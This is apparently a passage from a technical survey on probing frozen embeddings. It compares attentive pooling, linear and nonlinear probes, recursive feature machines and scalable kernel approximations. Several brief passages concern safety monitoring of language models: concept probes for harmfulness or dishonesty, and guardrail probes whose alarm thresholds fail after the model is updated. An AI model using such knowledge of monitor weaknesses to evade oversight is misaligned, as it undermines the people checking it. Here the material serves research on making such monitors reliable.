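The next table shows how much the 32-query probe gained over a linear probe for encoders with different pretraining. The k-NN column gives the accuracy of a classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours in the embedding and trains no weights. DiT is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise.

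| Encoder | k-NN | Linear probe | 32 queries | Gain over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL | 8.3% | 32.7% | 57.0% | +24.3 |
| MAE, ViT-S | 26.7% | 47.4% | 64.6% | +17.2 |
| SimMIM, ViT-B | 15.1% | 51.5% | 65.1% | +13.6 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 46.1% | 67.7% | 75.6% | +7.9 |
| MAE, ViT-L | 58.2% | 76.0% | 79.3% | +3.3 |
| CLIP, ViT-L | 77.2% | 82.3% | 83.4% | +1.1 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.8% | +0.5 |
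| DINOv3, ViT-L | 85.3% | 86.6% | 87.1% | +0.5 |

Attentive probing adds about a point or less for CLIP and the DINO family, whose pretraining produces a good summary vector. It adds much more for encoders trained only to reconstruct or generate images, although the gain is smaller for larger MAE models. DINOv3 with a plain linear probe scores higher than the fine-tuned MAE of the same size, but it was trained on 1.7 billion images and MAE on 1.3 million.

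The attentive probe also helped when labels were scarce. With 5% of the ImageNet labels, it closed 75% of the gap between MAE's linear probe and full fine-tuning, compared with 50% with all the labels. At the sixth of MAE's 12 layers, it reached 69.6% accuracy, against 45.8% for a linear probe, so the middle layers contain a lot of class information that ordinary pooling misses.

Some attentive probes contain a full transformer block with several million weights. Their success is weaker evidence about the encoder, for the same reason that Hewitt and Liang distrusted large probes on language models. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues left out a version that first passes the tokens through a trained attention layer, even though it reached 74.8% on MAE ViT-B, because they did not consider it comparable to a linear probe.

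A summary that works for classification may be too coarse for other tasks. In *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning* (Chun, Jeong and Kim, 2025), a network predicts how a robot's actions will change the DINO tokens of a scene, and a planner picks the actions that lead closest to a goal image. Across six simulated tasks, planning succeeded 69.8% of the time with all patch tokens, 69.7% with a random half of them and 50.7% with the CLS token alone. The CLS token was nearly as good as the patches for steering a point through a maze (96.7% versus 98.3%) but much worse for pushing granular material into place (20% versus 75%). Each task had only 20 to 60 trials, so small differences are not reliable.

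### Newer masked encoders

CAPI is a newer masked encoder that predicts the clusters of missing patches instead of their pixels (Darcet, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025, *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling*). Training uses two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher processes the whole image, and an online clustering step sorts its patch vectors into 16,384 clusters. The student receives 35% of the patches and learns to predict the clusters of the rest. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

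CAPI has no CLS token to probe, so Darcet and colleagues used an attentive probe with one query. It has $2d^2 + (3 + c)d$ parameters for $c$ classes and $d$ numbers per token, or 3.1 million for their ViT-L, three times as many as a linear head. Trained on ImageNet-1k, CAPI reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for an MAE of the same size with the same kind of probe. Training on 142 million images raised CAPI's accuracy to 83.8%. DINOv2, which combines masked modelling with a loss on a global vector, reached 87.4% with a larger network.

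While developing CAPI, Darcet and colleagues found that clusters came to reflect a patch's position in the image as well as its content, a problem they call positional collapse. In the extreme case, the student could reach zero loss by predicting positions alone. They prevented this by making the clusters about equally common at every position.

Patch tokens from other masked encoders also carry position information. Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, computed the principal components of patch tokens. In every encoder they tested that uses masked modelling, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, some leading components mostly separated the left of the image from the right or the top from the bottom. DINO and a supervised encoder did not show this pattern.

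To find these components automatically, they compared photos with synthetic noise images. Let $P$ be the share of photos in which a component is positive at a given patch position, and $Q$ the share of noise images. The score is

$$s = \frac{2\,[PQ + (1 - P)(1 - Q)]}{\sqrt{P^2 + (1-P)^2} + \sqrt{Q^2 + (1-Q)^2}}.$$

If a component is positive 95% of the time in both sets, the score is 0.95, because the component does not depend on what the image shows. The score is 0.10 if the shares are 95% and 5%, and 0.71 if both are 50%. SOAP combines the scores over all positions and suppresses the components that score above 0.75. Every masked encoder had at least two such components.

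SOAP is a fixed linear map that needs no training. A trained probe can learn to ignore the same components, so SOAP mainly helps methods that use the tokens as they are. TokenCut, for example, separates an object from its background by applying the normalised cut to a graph of one image's patches. On one dataset, SOAP raised the overlap between TokenCut's result and the true object from 66% to 78% for CAPI and from 64% to 73% for DINOv2. For image classification by nearest neighbours, it added 1.3 points for MAE and less than half a point for the other models. SOAP should also have little effect on clustering averaged tokens, because every image has the same grid of positions and their contributions largely cancel in the average.

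### Pooling without labels

Clustering has no labels from which to learn queries as attentive probes do, so it needs another way to pool the tokens. Pooling also matters more for clustering than for a probe, because a trained probe can partly compensate for poor pooling by choosing its directions, which k-means and nearest neighbours cannot do. Darcet and colleagues pooled CAPI's patches without labels by reusing the attention layer that the network had learned for predicting missing patches. Compared with averaging the patches, this raised linear-probe accuracy from 77.1% to 81.1% and k-NN accuracy from 57.1% to 73.8%.

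Przewięźlikowski and colleagues tested several ways to weight MAE's tokens without labels, and then trained a linear classifier on each result:

| Source of the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the central patch, from MAE's attention | 65.2% |
| MAE's most concentrated attention head | 66.3% |
| MAE's average CLS attention | 67.8% |
| DINO's average CLS attention | 70.9% |
| Query learned with labels | 71.6% |

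Using DINO's attention works nearly as well as using the learned query, but it requires a second encoder, whose CLS token is a better embedding for this task (76.6%).

Another option is to learn the pooling from labels on a different dataset. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* trained a probe on ImageNet and applied it unchanged to photos of 200 bird species. The share of photos whose nearest neighbour showed the same species rose from 16.3% to 57.1% for MAE and from 75.0% to 80.3% for CLIP. For car models, the share rose from 12.7% to 34.2% for MAE but fell from 48.3% to 44.2% for the masked encoder BEiTv2. Training on ImageNet labels probably emphasises some details over others, much as it did for the supervised encoders that Lowe and colleagues clustered.

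None of these experiments included k-means on the differently pooled vectors, so their evidence about clustering is indirect, though it fits Lowe and colleagues' finding that MAE embeddings cluster poorly without fine-tuning. For images with one main object, the CLS token of a DINO-family encoder is a safer starting point than averaged MAE patches. If the relevant property occupies only a few patches, as in the tumour example, the CLS token may miss it too because it attends to the main object. Clustering a small labelled sample with each candidate pooling method would show which one best separates the classes you want.

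## Linear against nonlinear probes on the same embeddings

After pooling, each input is a single vector, and the remaining choice is how to turn it into a score. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. Nonlinear probes can also multiply the numbers together, compare them with thresholds, or compare the whole vector with stored examples. On embeddings from strong encoders, nonlinear probes usually improve little on linear ones, and some of the reported gains probably come from the probe or its training.

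### The main nonlinear probes

Kernel ridge regression predicts a number from an input's similarity to the $n$ training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j\, k(x, x_j), \qquad (K + \lambda I)\,\alpha = y.$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel values for all pairs of training embeddings, $y$ holds their targets, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights $\alpha$ come from solving one system of linear equations. With a Gaussian kernel, the prediction depends mostly on the training examples near $x$.

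A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel computes a similar sum, $\sum_j a_j y_j\, k(x, x_j) + b$, with labels $y_j = \pm 1$. Training sets the weights $a_j$ to make the margin in the kernel's feature space as wide as possible, and only the support vectors get nonzero weights.

A quadratic probe, $f(x) = x^\top A x + w \cdot x + b$, has a weight for every product of two coordinates. A low-rank version keeps only $R$ products of linear scores:

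$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \alpha_r\,(v_r \cdot x + b_r)(v_r' \cdot x + b_r') + w \cdot x + b.$$

One such product is enough for the XOR points, since their label is the sign of $x_1 x_2$.

A small neural network, or multilayer perceptron, computes $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit. With $\sigma(u) = \max(u, 0)$, two hidden units solve XOR because the score $\sigma(x_1 + x_2) + \sigma(-x_1 - x_2) - 1$ equals 1 when the coordinates have the same sign and −1 when they differ.

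A decision tree applies a series of tests to single coordinates, such as whether the 17th coordinate exceeds 0.3, and makes the same prediction for every input that reaches the same endpoint. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Gradient boosting, which the XGBoost software implements, adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors.

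These probes differ greatly in how many numbers they have to fit:

| Probe on a 768-number embedding | Fitted numbers for one score |
|---|---|
| Linear | 769 |
| Quadratic with one product ($R = 1$) | about 2,300 |
| Network with 64 hidden units | 49,281 |
| Full quadratic | 296,065 |
| Kernel ridge regression | one per training example |

A quadratic probe is a linear probe on the embedding plus all squares and pairwise products of its coordinates, so Cover's counting argument applies to it too. With 50,000 images and 768-dimensional embeddings, a full quadratic probe can normally fit any labelling perfectly, while a linear probe can practically never fit random labels.

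### Recursive feature machines

A Gaussian kernel treats all directions of the embedding alike. A recursive feature machine (RFM) learns which directions matter and measures distances mainly along those. Its kernel is

$$k_M(x, x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x - x')^\top M\,(x - x')}\right),$$

where $L$ is a width and $M$ is a matrix that the method learns in a loop:

1. Start with $M$ equal to the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distances.
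2. Fit kernel ridge regression with $k_M$ to get a predictor $f$.
3. Replace $M$ with the average of $\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$ over the training examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

The gradient $\nabla f$ points in the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. Suppose the label is the XOR of the first two coordinates of a 768-dimensional embedding, and $f$ has roughly learned $x_1 x_2$. Its gradient is $(x_2, x_1, 0, \dots, 0)$. Averaged over the four corners $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, $M$ has ones in its first two diagonal entries and zeros everywhere else, so the next round uses only those two coordinates. If the label instead depends on a single direction $w$, all gradients are parallel to $w$, so $w$ is the leading eigenvector of $M$.

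Researchers use the method on language models to get that eigenvector. RFMs were originally a tool for tabular data, according to the Fields Institute talk abstract *Feature learning, alignment and the linear representation hypothesis*. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) trains one RFM on each layer of a language model to detect a concept such as harmfulness or dishonesty, extracts the leading directions, and fits a final predictor on the features from all layers. Adding a multiple of a direction to the model's internal vectors steers its output towards the concept. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* does the same with notes and chords in the music model MusicGen. Both papers use the nonlinear probe to find a linear direction.

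*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) measured how well RFMs detect concepts in Qwen and Llama models. On IMDb film reviews, RFMs averaged 95.6% accuracy across the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 73.1% for LoRA and 65.5% for ReFT, two methods that adapt the model. The comparison includes no linear probe, so it doesn't show that the concepts need a curved boundary.

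### Which probes survive a change of coordinates

Two models can behave identically but have different embeddings. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, work out how different the embeddings can be and what this implies for the choice of probe.

Let $h(x)$ and $h_*(x)$ be the last-layer vectors of two language models, each with $d$ numbers. Each model multiplies its vector by a matrix, $\Lambda$ or $\Lambda_*$, to get a score for every possible next word. If the scores always agree, then

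$$\Lambda_* h_*(x) = \Lambda h(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Suppose both matrices have rank $d$ and the vectors $h(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions. Because $\Lambda_*$ has rank $d$, it has a left inverse, so $h_*(x) = B h(x)$ for a fixed matrix $B$. Substituting gives $\Lambda_* B = \Lambda$, and since $\Lambda$ also has rank $d$, $B$ must be invertible. If the models also add a constant to each word's score, the vectors can differ by a shift too, which makes the relation an affine map, $h_* = Bh + c$. Lee and Kondor also prove that models whose outputs agree approximately have approximately aligned vectors.

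If a probe can read a property from one of these models, a probe of the same kind should be able to read it from the other. Linear probes meet this requirement because a linear score is still linear after an affine change of coordinates. Decision trees and probes limited to a few coordinates do not, because a property stored in one coordinate of $h$ can be spread over all the coordinates of $h_*$.

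Lee and Kondor call a family of probes shallow if all its members are weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of continuous functions. They prove that the only nonzero shallow families that are stable under affine maps are the polynomials up to some degree, with degree 1 giving linear probes and degree 2 quadratic probes. For example, the one-dimensional family $a \sin x + b \cos x$ is closed under shifts, but stretching the axis turns $\sin x$ into $\sin 2x$, $\sin 3x$ and so on, and no finite list can produce all of these. Stretching the axis doesn't change a polynomial's degree. The family also has to include all lower degrees, because shifting $x^2$ by 1 gives $x^2 + 2x + 1$.

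The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its definition of "shallow". A network with 64 hidden units is also stable, because its first layer can absorb any affine map. The theorem excludes it only because the sum of two such networks needs 128 hidden units, so the family isn't closed under addition. Low-rank quadratic probes aren't closed under addition either, yet Lee and Kondor use them in their experiments because affine maps preserve the rank. The theorem therefore gives good reason to distrust sparse and tree-based probes in claims about how a model represents something, but weaker reason to prefer polynomials to small networks.

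The result also concerns which functions a probe family can express, but training is more likely to produce some of those functions than others. A ridge penalty suppresses low-variance directions, and an affine map changes which directions have low variance, so a penalised linear probe can give different predictions on two equivalent models. The exact argument covers only the last layer, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that earlier layers may have other symmetries.

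The stability test applied 20 random affine maps after fitting a regression in 64 dimensions. Converting the full quadratic probe to the new coordinates reproduced its predictions to within rounding error. A probe restricted to the 50 best products in the original coordinates had an $R^2$ of −18.3 in the new ones.

### A task that needs a product

On the XOR problem embedded in 64 dimensions, Lee and Kondor's linear probe stayed at 50% balanced accuracy, while their quadratic probe reached 100%. They then placed $2N$ points of alternating class around a circle, for $N$ between 2 and 8. Polynomials of degree $N - 1$ did no better than chance, while polynomials of degree $N$ scored at least 0.985 on held-out points.

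Subject–verb agreement is a natural version of XOR. "Dogs run" and "dog runs" agree, while "dogs runs" and "dog run" do not, so agreement depends on whether the two words match in number. For three sizes of the language model Pythia, Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical features and applied them to the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores for each pair of words. They trained a second probe on these scores to predict agreement. The table shows the second probe's AUROC.

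| Pythia model | Linear | Full quadratic | One product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The one-product probe beats the linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The linear probe does better than chance, probably because singular and plural are not equally common, which makes agreement more likely for some words than for others. The full quadratic probe can represent everything the one-product probe can, but it has 1,891 weights compared with fewer than 200. The full quadratic probe overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its training data.

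These probes work on the 60 linear scores, so they need labels for the grammatical features as well as for agreement. Linear and product-based probes trained directly on the two words' raw vectors scored 20 to 32 points below the one-product probe. Each word's grammatical number is linearly readable, and the task only requires combining the two. The same approach works when the features to combine are known in advance, as in Lee and Kondor's test for replies that either comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. A linear probe on two scores, one for the risk of the prompt and one for refusal in the reply, had an AUROC of 0.906, and adding a single product raised it to 0.976.

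### Where linear probes hold their own

Most properties that people probe for are not built as products. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could detect concepts in frozen image embeddings, normally training on 500 images with the concept and 500 without. The datasets include CelebA, where the concepts are 39 facial attributes, and ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photos where the concepts are artefacts of how the photos were taken. Two nonlinear probes served as an upper limit: a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to classify tabular data. The table shows the average AUROC on DINOv2 embeddings.

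| Probe | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the class means | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian-kernel support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| TabPFN | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues found no significant difference between the two trained linear probes and the nonlinear ones. How the hyperplane was chosen mattered more, since the line between the class means scored five points lower. ISIC contributes only four concepts, so the CelebA result is stronger evidence.

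Results are similar for models that forecast time series. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) compared ridge regression with a neural network on the same features. The network raised the median score by 0.046 for oscillation frequency and by 0.029 for seasonal dependence, but it did not improve predictions of trend slope.

Using a small neural network instead of a linear probe also gave little protection when the underlying model changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept probes and their alarm thresholds fixed while updating the model. The old threshold failed for the linear probe in eight of nine settings and for the network in seven. For both probes, resetting the threshold brought the false-alarm rate to between half and twice its target in all nine settings.

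### Masked-reconstruction features and 37 emeralds

Nonlinear probes are likely to help with masked autoencoders, since fine-tuning a single block raised MAE's accuracy a good deal. In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) compared probes on four encoders of the same size, using 37 images of emeralds graded into three classes by their visible flaws. They trained each probe on 36 images, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every image. As a control, they also ran the probes on random 768-dimensional vectors.

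| Embedding | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on ImageNet | 0.768 | 0.604 | 0.713 |
| SigLIP 2, trained with captions | 0.735 | 0.706 | 0.596 |
| MAE | 0.636 | 0.713 | 0.603 |
| DINOv3 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.497 |
| Random vectors | 0.474 | 0.689 | 0.403 |

Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost raised MAE's AUROC from 0.636 to 0.713. But XGBoost scored 0.689 on random vectors, which contain no information about emeralds. When Hackett and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times, only 2.3% of the shuffles scored as high as MAE with XGBoost. However, they ran 20 such tests, and about one of them would be expected to fall below 5% by chance. They describe the nonlinear gains as a source of hypotheses. The best result overall still came from a linear probe on the supervised encoder, so even if MAE's gain is real, changing the encoder helped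 more than changing the probe.

### Sound attributes in CLAP

The audio encoder CLAP learns from sounds paired with text, much as CLIP learns from images and captions. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, have much more data, with between 34,000 and 525,000 clips per dataset. They altered each clip to give it a known property and trained three probes to predict that property from CLAP's 512 numbers. One was linear, one was a network with 64 hidden units, and one was kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel. The properties were:

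- reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade in a room
- loudness
- spectral centroid, the average frequency of the sound in hertz, weighted by strength
- relative pitch, which is the spectral centroid on a logarithmic scale, in semitones

Each cell shows the $R^2$ of the linear probe, the network and the kernel probe, in that order.

| Property | White noise | Single notes (NSynth) | Speech (VCTK) | Songs (MusDB18) |
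|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation | 0.95 / 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Loudness | 0.99 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.90 / 0.92 |
| Spectral centroid | below −1 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.90 / 0.85 | below −1 / 0.82 / 0.89 | below −1 / 0.40 / 0.60 |
| Relative pitch | 0.97 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.36 / 0.64 / 0.70 |

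For reverberation and loudness, the gains from nonlinear probes range from almost nothing to 0.16. Martel and colleagues conclude that the spectral centroid, by contrast, generally lies on a curved surface, where no linear probe can recover it.

The linear probe's failure on the centroid is probably a training problem. A linear probe has an offset, so it can always score 0 by predicting the average. On white noise it scored below −1, and with 513 parameters and about 80,000 training clips it could hardly have overfit. The optimiser, AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, changes each parameter by roughly 0.001 per step. Training on white noise lasted at most about 31,000 steps, so the offset could reach about 31, while the centroids average a few thousand hertz. If the probe had to predict hertz directly, training ended before the offset could get close. The network can reach large outputs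 sooner because it multiplies two layers of weights, and the kernel probe is solved exactly. The linear probe also did best on the two largest datasets, where training takes the most steps.

The results for relative pitch support this explanation. If the centroids are spread evenly between 500 and 5,000 Hz, a linear function of their logarithm explains 93% of their variance. The linear probe predicted the logarithm on white noise with an $R^2$ of 0.97, so the best linear probe for the centroid itself should score at least about 0.8. Martel and colleagues found the same pattern in eight other audio models, but that doesn't settle the question if they trained those probes the same way. Ridge regression, which also has an exact solution, would show how much of the gap is real. Some of the gains for loudness and pitch on MusDB18, the smallest dataset, may have the same cause.

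### When neither kind of probe works

A more flexible probe can't recover a property that the encoder has discarded, but encoders rarely discard information completely. Two different inputs almost always get slightly different vectors, so a lookup table could still tell them apart. In practice, a probe can recover the property only if these differences are large and regular enough to learn from the available labels.

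*The Perception-Physics Paradox* (Yao, Polesello and colleagues, 2026) introduced TC-Bench, a dataset of infrared satellite images of tropical cyclones with the air pressure at the centre of each storm. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and storms below 980 hectopascals count as intense. The paper tested whether probes on frozen encoders can predict this pressure. It divided the error by the standard deviation of the pressure, so an error of 1 is about as bad as always predicting the average.

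| Method | Moderate storms | Intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| Network probe on DINOv3 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Transformer probe on DINOv3 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe on V-JEPA 2, a video encoder | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-18 trained on the images from scratch | | 0.40 |

The transformer probe improved the predictions for moderate storms but not for intense ones. In DINOv3's embedding, intense storms lie closer together and vary along about 60% fewer effective dimensions than moderate ones. Yao and colleagues attribute this to intense storms looking alike, with a clear eye surrounded by cloud, even when their pressures differ a lot. The ResNet's lower error suggests that the images contain more information about pressure than the probes could extract, though the gap is modest and the two errors may not be scaled by exactly the same standard deviation. V-JEPA 2 with only a linear probe did better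 than DINOv3, although it received several frames. For this task, changing the encoder would help more than making the probe more flexible.

CLIP's text encoder loses information at the pooling step. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, took captions made of up to five simple sentences and changed one spatial relation in each, for example from "on" to "beneath". They trained probes to name the relation in the original captions, then tested them on the changed ones. Each probe's score is how often it named the new relation, minus the 6% expected by chance. On the pooled vector, a linear probe scored 0.066 and a network with two hidden layers scored 0.086. A linear probe on word counts scored 0.359. On the vectors of the relation word itself, a linear probe scored 0.930 out of a possible 0.938.

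So the relation is easy to read before pooling, but a nonlinear probe after pooling recovers almost none of it. Caption length explains part of the loss, since the linear probe on the pooled vector scored 0.487 when the caption was cut to the edited sentence. The network had only about 1,200 training captions for 16 relations, and Garg and Shani note that they can't rule out a nonlinear encoding. These results cover only text, so they don't show whether CLIP's image encoder keeps the positions of objects.

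### How a flexible probe can manufacture a result

A flexible probe can also succeed when the embedding contributes little to the result. Control tasks detect one such case, in which the probe memorises its labels. Steier found another while testing models that predict molecular properties.

Many properties of a molecule depend on its composition, which is the atoms it contains and their proportions. To measure what the models' embeddings encode about structure, the arrangement of those atoms, *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) first removes composition from the embeddings. It predicts each number in the embedding from the composition by linear regression and keeps only the residual, the part the regression can't explain. A probe on the residual should then find only information about structure.

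Steier checked this with the average atomic mass, which is a weighted sum of the element proportions and does not depend on structure. A probe on the residual should therefore score 0.

| Model | Ridge regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| MACE, pretrained on many materials | −0.003 | 0.95 |
| ANI-2x | −0.002 | 0.93 |
| ViSNet | −0.003 | 0.89 |
| SchNet | −0.003 | 0.85 |
| MACE, trained on small molecules | −0.003 | 0.71 |
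| DimeNet++ | −0.003 | 0.68 |

The trees recover most of a signal that the procedure was meant to remove. Linear regression removes only the linear part of composition, and any curved function of composition stays in the residual. Suppose composition is a single number $c$ that equals 0, 1 or 3 equally often, and one coordinate of the embedding is $c^2$. The best linear prediction of $c^2$ from $c$ leaves these residuals:

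| $c$ | $c^2$ | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.29 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.43 |

The residual is uncorrelated with $c$, so a linear probe scores exactly 0. But each value of $c$ has its own residual, so a tree with two thresholds can recover $c$ exactly. The trees' score reflects information about composition that remains in the residual, so it isn't evidence about structure. A researcher who used boosted trees to predict a property that depends on both composition and structure, such as the energy gap between a molecule's electron levels, would overestimate how much structural information the model encodes.

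Steier recommends linear probes after any linear removal of a concept, but a low linear score doesn't rule out structural information in nonlinear form. When only molecules with the same formula are compared, composition can't explain the results. In that test, a linear classifier on the residuals of the model PaiNN picked the molecule with the larger energy gap in 94.6% of pairs, compared with 52.5%, close to chance, for the part of the embedding that composition explains.

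Probes can also learn a task without much help from pretraining. *Can phenotypic activity be predicted without experimental readouts?* (2026) predicts whether a chemical will affect cells, using molecular embeddings from CLOOME and CellCLIP. On one set of compounds, switching from a linear probe to a network raised CLOOME's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.607. A network trained from scratch on the chemical fingerprints that CLOOME takes as input reached 0.606, so the pretrained embedding gave almost no advantage. PhysChem, a simpler molecular representation, scored 0.643 with the same network.

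*Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) controls for the probe's flexibility by running XGBoost with the same settings on a description of each material's composition alone. If the embedding beats that baseline, the probe's flexibility can't explain the difference.

### What the gap between the scores can reveal

When a nonlinear probe beats a linear one on held-out data, its extra flexibility helped predict those labels, but this alone doesn't show that the encoder stores the property nonlinearly. The gap can also come from an undertrained linear probe, as with the spectral centroid, or from the choice of labels, as with Othello, where it appeared when probes had to predict black and white instead of "mine" and "yours".

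The number of labels also affects the gap between linear and nonlinear probes. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared linear probes with two-layer networks on language models. On a dataset with 565 examples, the network scored lower in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another with 15,384 examples, it scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 in F1. The tasks also differ, so dataset size may not explain the whole difference. But a tie on a few hundred examples is weak evidence that an embedding is linear, because the network may have had too little data to find nonlinear structure. Training both probes on growing subsets of the labels is a better check. If the network's lead is still growing at the full size, more labels would probably widen it.

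The gain from a nonlinear probe also depends on the quality of the embedding. In *NeuCo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for satellite data, replacing linear probes with neural networks raised $R^2$ by less than 0.06 on average for the best embeddings and by more for weaker ones. A large gain may therefore mean that a better encoder would help more than a better probe.

The choice of layer can bias a comparison between probes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* fitted its network at the layer that suited the linear probe, which favours the linear probe. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* tested XGBoost and the linear probe on every layer, but tested the network only on the layer that worked best for XGBoost. A fair comparison selects the layer and penalty separately for each probe, using validation data.

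Small gaps can also be noise. Suppose a linear and a nonlinear probe disagree on 40 of 1,000 test images, and the nonlinear probe is right on 25 and the linear probe on 15. The nonlinear probe leads by one percentage point, but two equally good probes would split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time.

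## What kernel methods cost in computation, labels and robustness

A kernel probe needs more memory, labels and tuning than a linear probe, even where it gains a point or two of accuracy. It also behaves differently when the data change.

### The arithmetic for a million embeddings

Suppose a dataset has one million embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, divided into 1,000 classes. The embeddings take 4 GB as 32-bit numbers. A linear probe has 1,024 weights and an offset for each class, or about one million numbers.

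An exact kernel method compares every pair of points, so for $n = 10^6$ points its kernel matrix has 10¹² entries and takes up 4 TB in single precision. Solving kernel ridge regression directly takes about $n^3/3$ operations, here $3 \times 10^{17}$. A GPU that sustains 10¹³ operations per second would need about nine hours, so memory is a bigger obstacle than time.

| Method | Feature or kernel matrix | Fitted weights | Multiplications per prediction |
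|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4 GB | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kernel with 10,000 landmarks or random features | 40 GB | 10 million | 20 million |
| Exact kernel | 4 TB | 1 billion | 2 billion |

The exact kernel stays expensive after training, because each prediction compares the new input with all one million training examples.

None of this matters for small datasets. In *Have ASkotch*, Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2024) consider direct solution unsuitable from about 10,000 points. That limit is cautious, since the kernel matrix for 10,000 points takes only 400 MB. For 100,000 points it takes 40 GB, close to the limit of a single large GPU.

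### Landmarks: the Nyström approximation

The Nyström approximation compares each point with a small set of landmarks instead of with all the others:

1. Pick $m$ training embeddings at random as landmarks $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_m$.
2. Compute the kernel between all $n$ training points and the landmarks ($K_{nm}$), and among the landmarks themselves ($K_{mm}$).
3. Solve $(K_{nm}^\top K_{nm} + \lambda n K_{mm})\,a = K_{nm}^\top y$ for the $m$ coefficients $a$.
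4. Predict with $f(x) = \sum_j a_j\, k(x, \tilde x_j)$.

With 10,000 landmarks, $K_{nm}$ takes up 40 GB. A solver can compute it in blocks and discard each block after use, so the whole matrix never has to fit in memory.

The Nyström method approximates the full kernel matrix as $K_{nm} K_{mm}^{-1} K_{nm}^\top$. With one landmark $l$ and a Gaussian kernel, the estimated similarity of $x$ and $x'$ is $k(x, l)\,k(l, x')$. If both points have a similarity of 0.8 to the landmark, the estimate is 0.64, but the true value can range from 0.41, if the points lie on opposite sides of the landmark, to 1, if they coincide. Adding landmarks narrows this range.

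Rudi, Camoriano and Rosasco (2015), in *Less is More*, prove that enough landmarks give the same guarantee on prediction error as the exact method. The number depends on the effective dimension, which is the kernel version of the effective number of weights in ridge regression:

$$\mathcal{N}(\lambda) = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_i + \lambda}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the variances along the principal directions of the kernel's feature space. If the sampling favours points that strongly influence their own predictions, the theorem requires a number of landmarks proportional to $\mathcal{N}(\lambda)$, up to a logarithmic factor. Uniform sampling can require more because it may miss unusual points. For a Gaussian kernel with $\lambda = 0.001$, the formula for uniform sampling requires at most about 62,000 landmarks at 95% confidence. Using 10,000 landmarks is a practical choice that the theorem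 may not cover.

Using fewer landmarks also regularises the probe by restricting the functions it can fit. Rudi and colleagues suggest adding landmarks step by step and choosing the number that gives the lowest error on held-out data.

### Random Fourier features

Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, proposed replacing the kernel with random features whose inner products approximate it. For a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, the method works as follows:

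1. Draw $D$ random vectors $\omega_i$, with each coordinate from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sigma$.
2. Draw $D$ offsets $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$.
3. Convert each embedding into $D$ features, $\phi_i(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(\omega_i \cdot x + b_i)$.
4. Train a linear probe on the features.

To see why this works, multiply the cosines for two points:

$$2\cos(\omega \cdot x + b)\cos(\omega \cdot x' + b) = \cos(\omega \cdot (x - x')) + \cos(\omega \cdot (x + x') + 2b).$$

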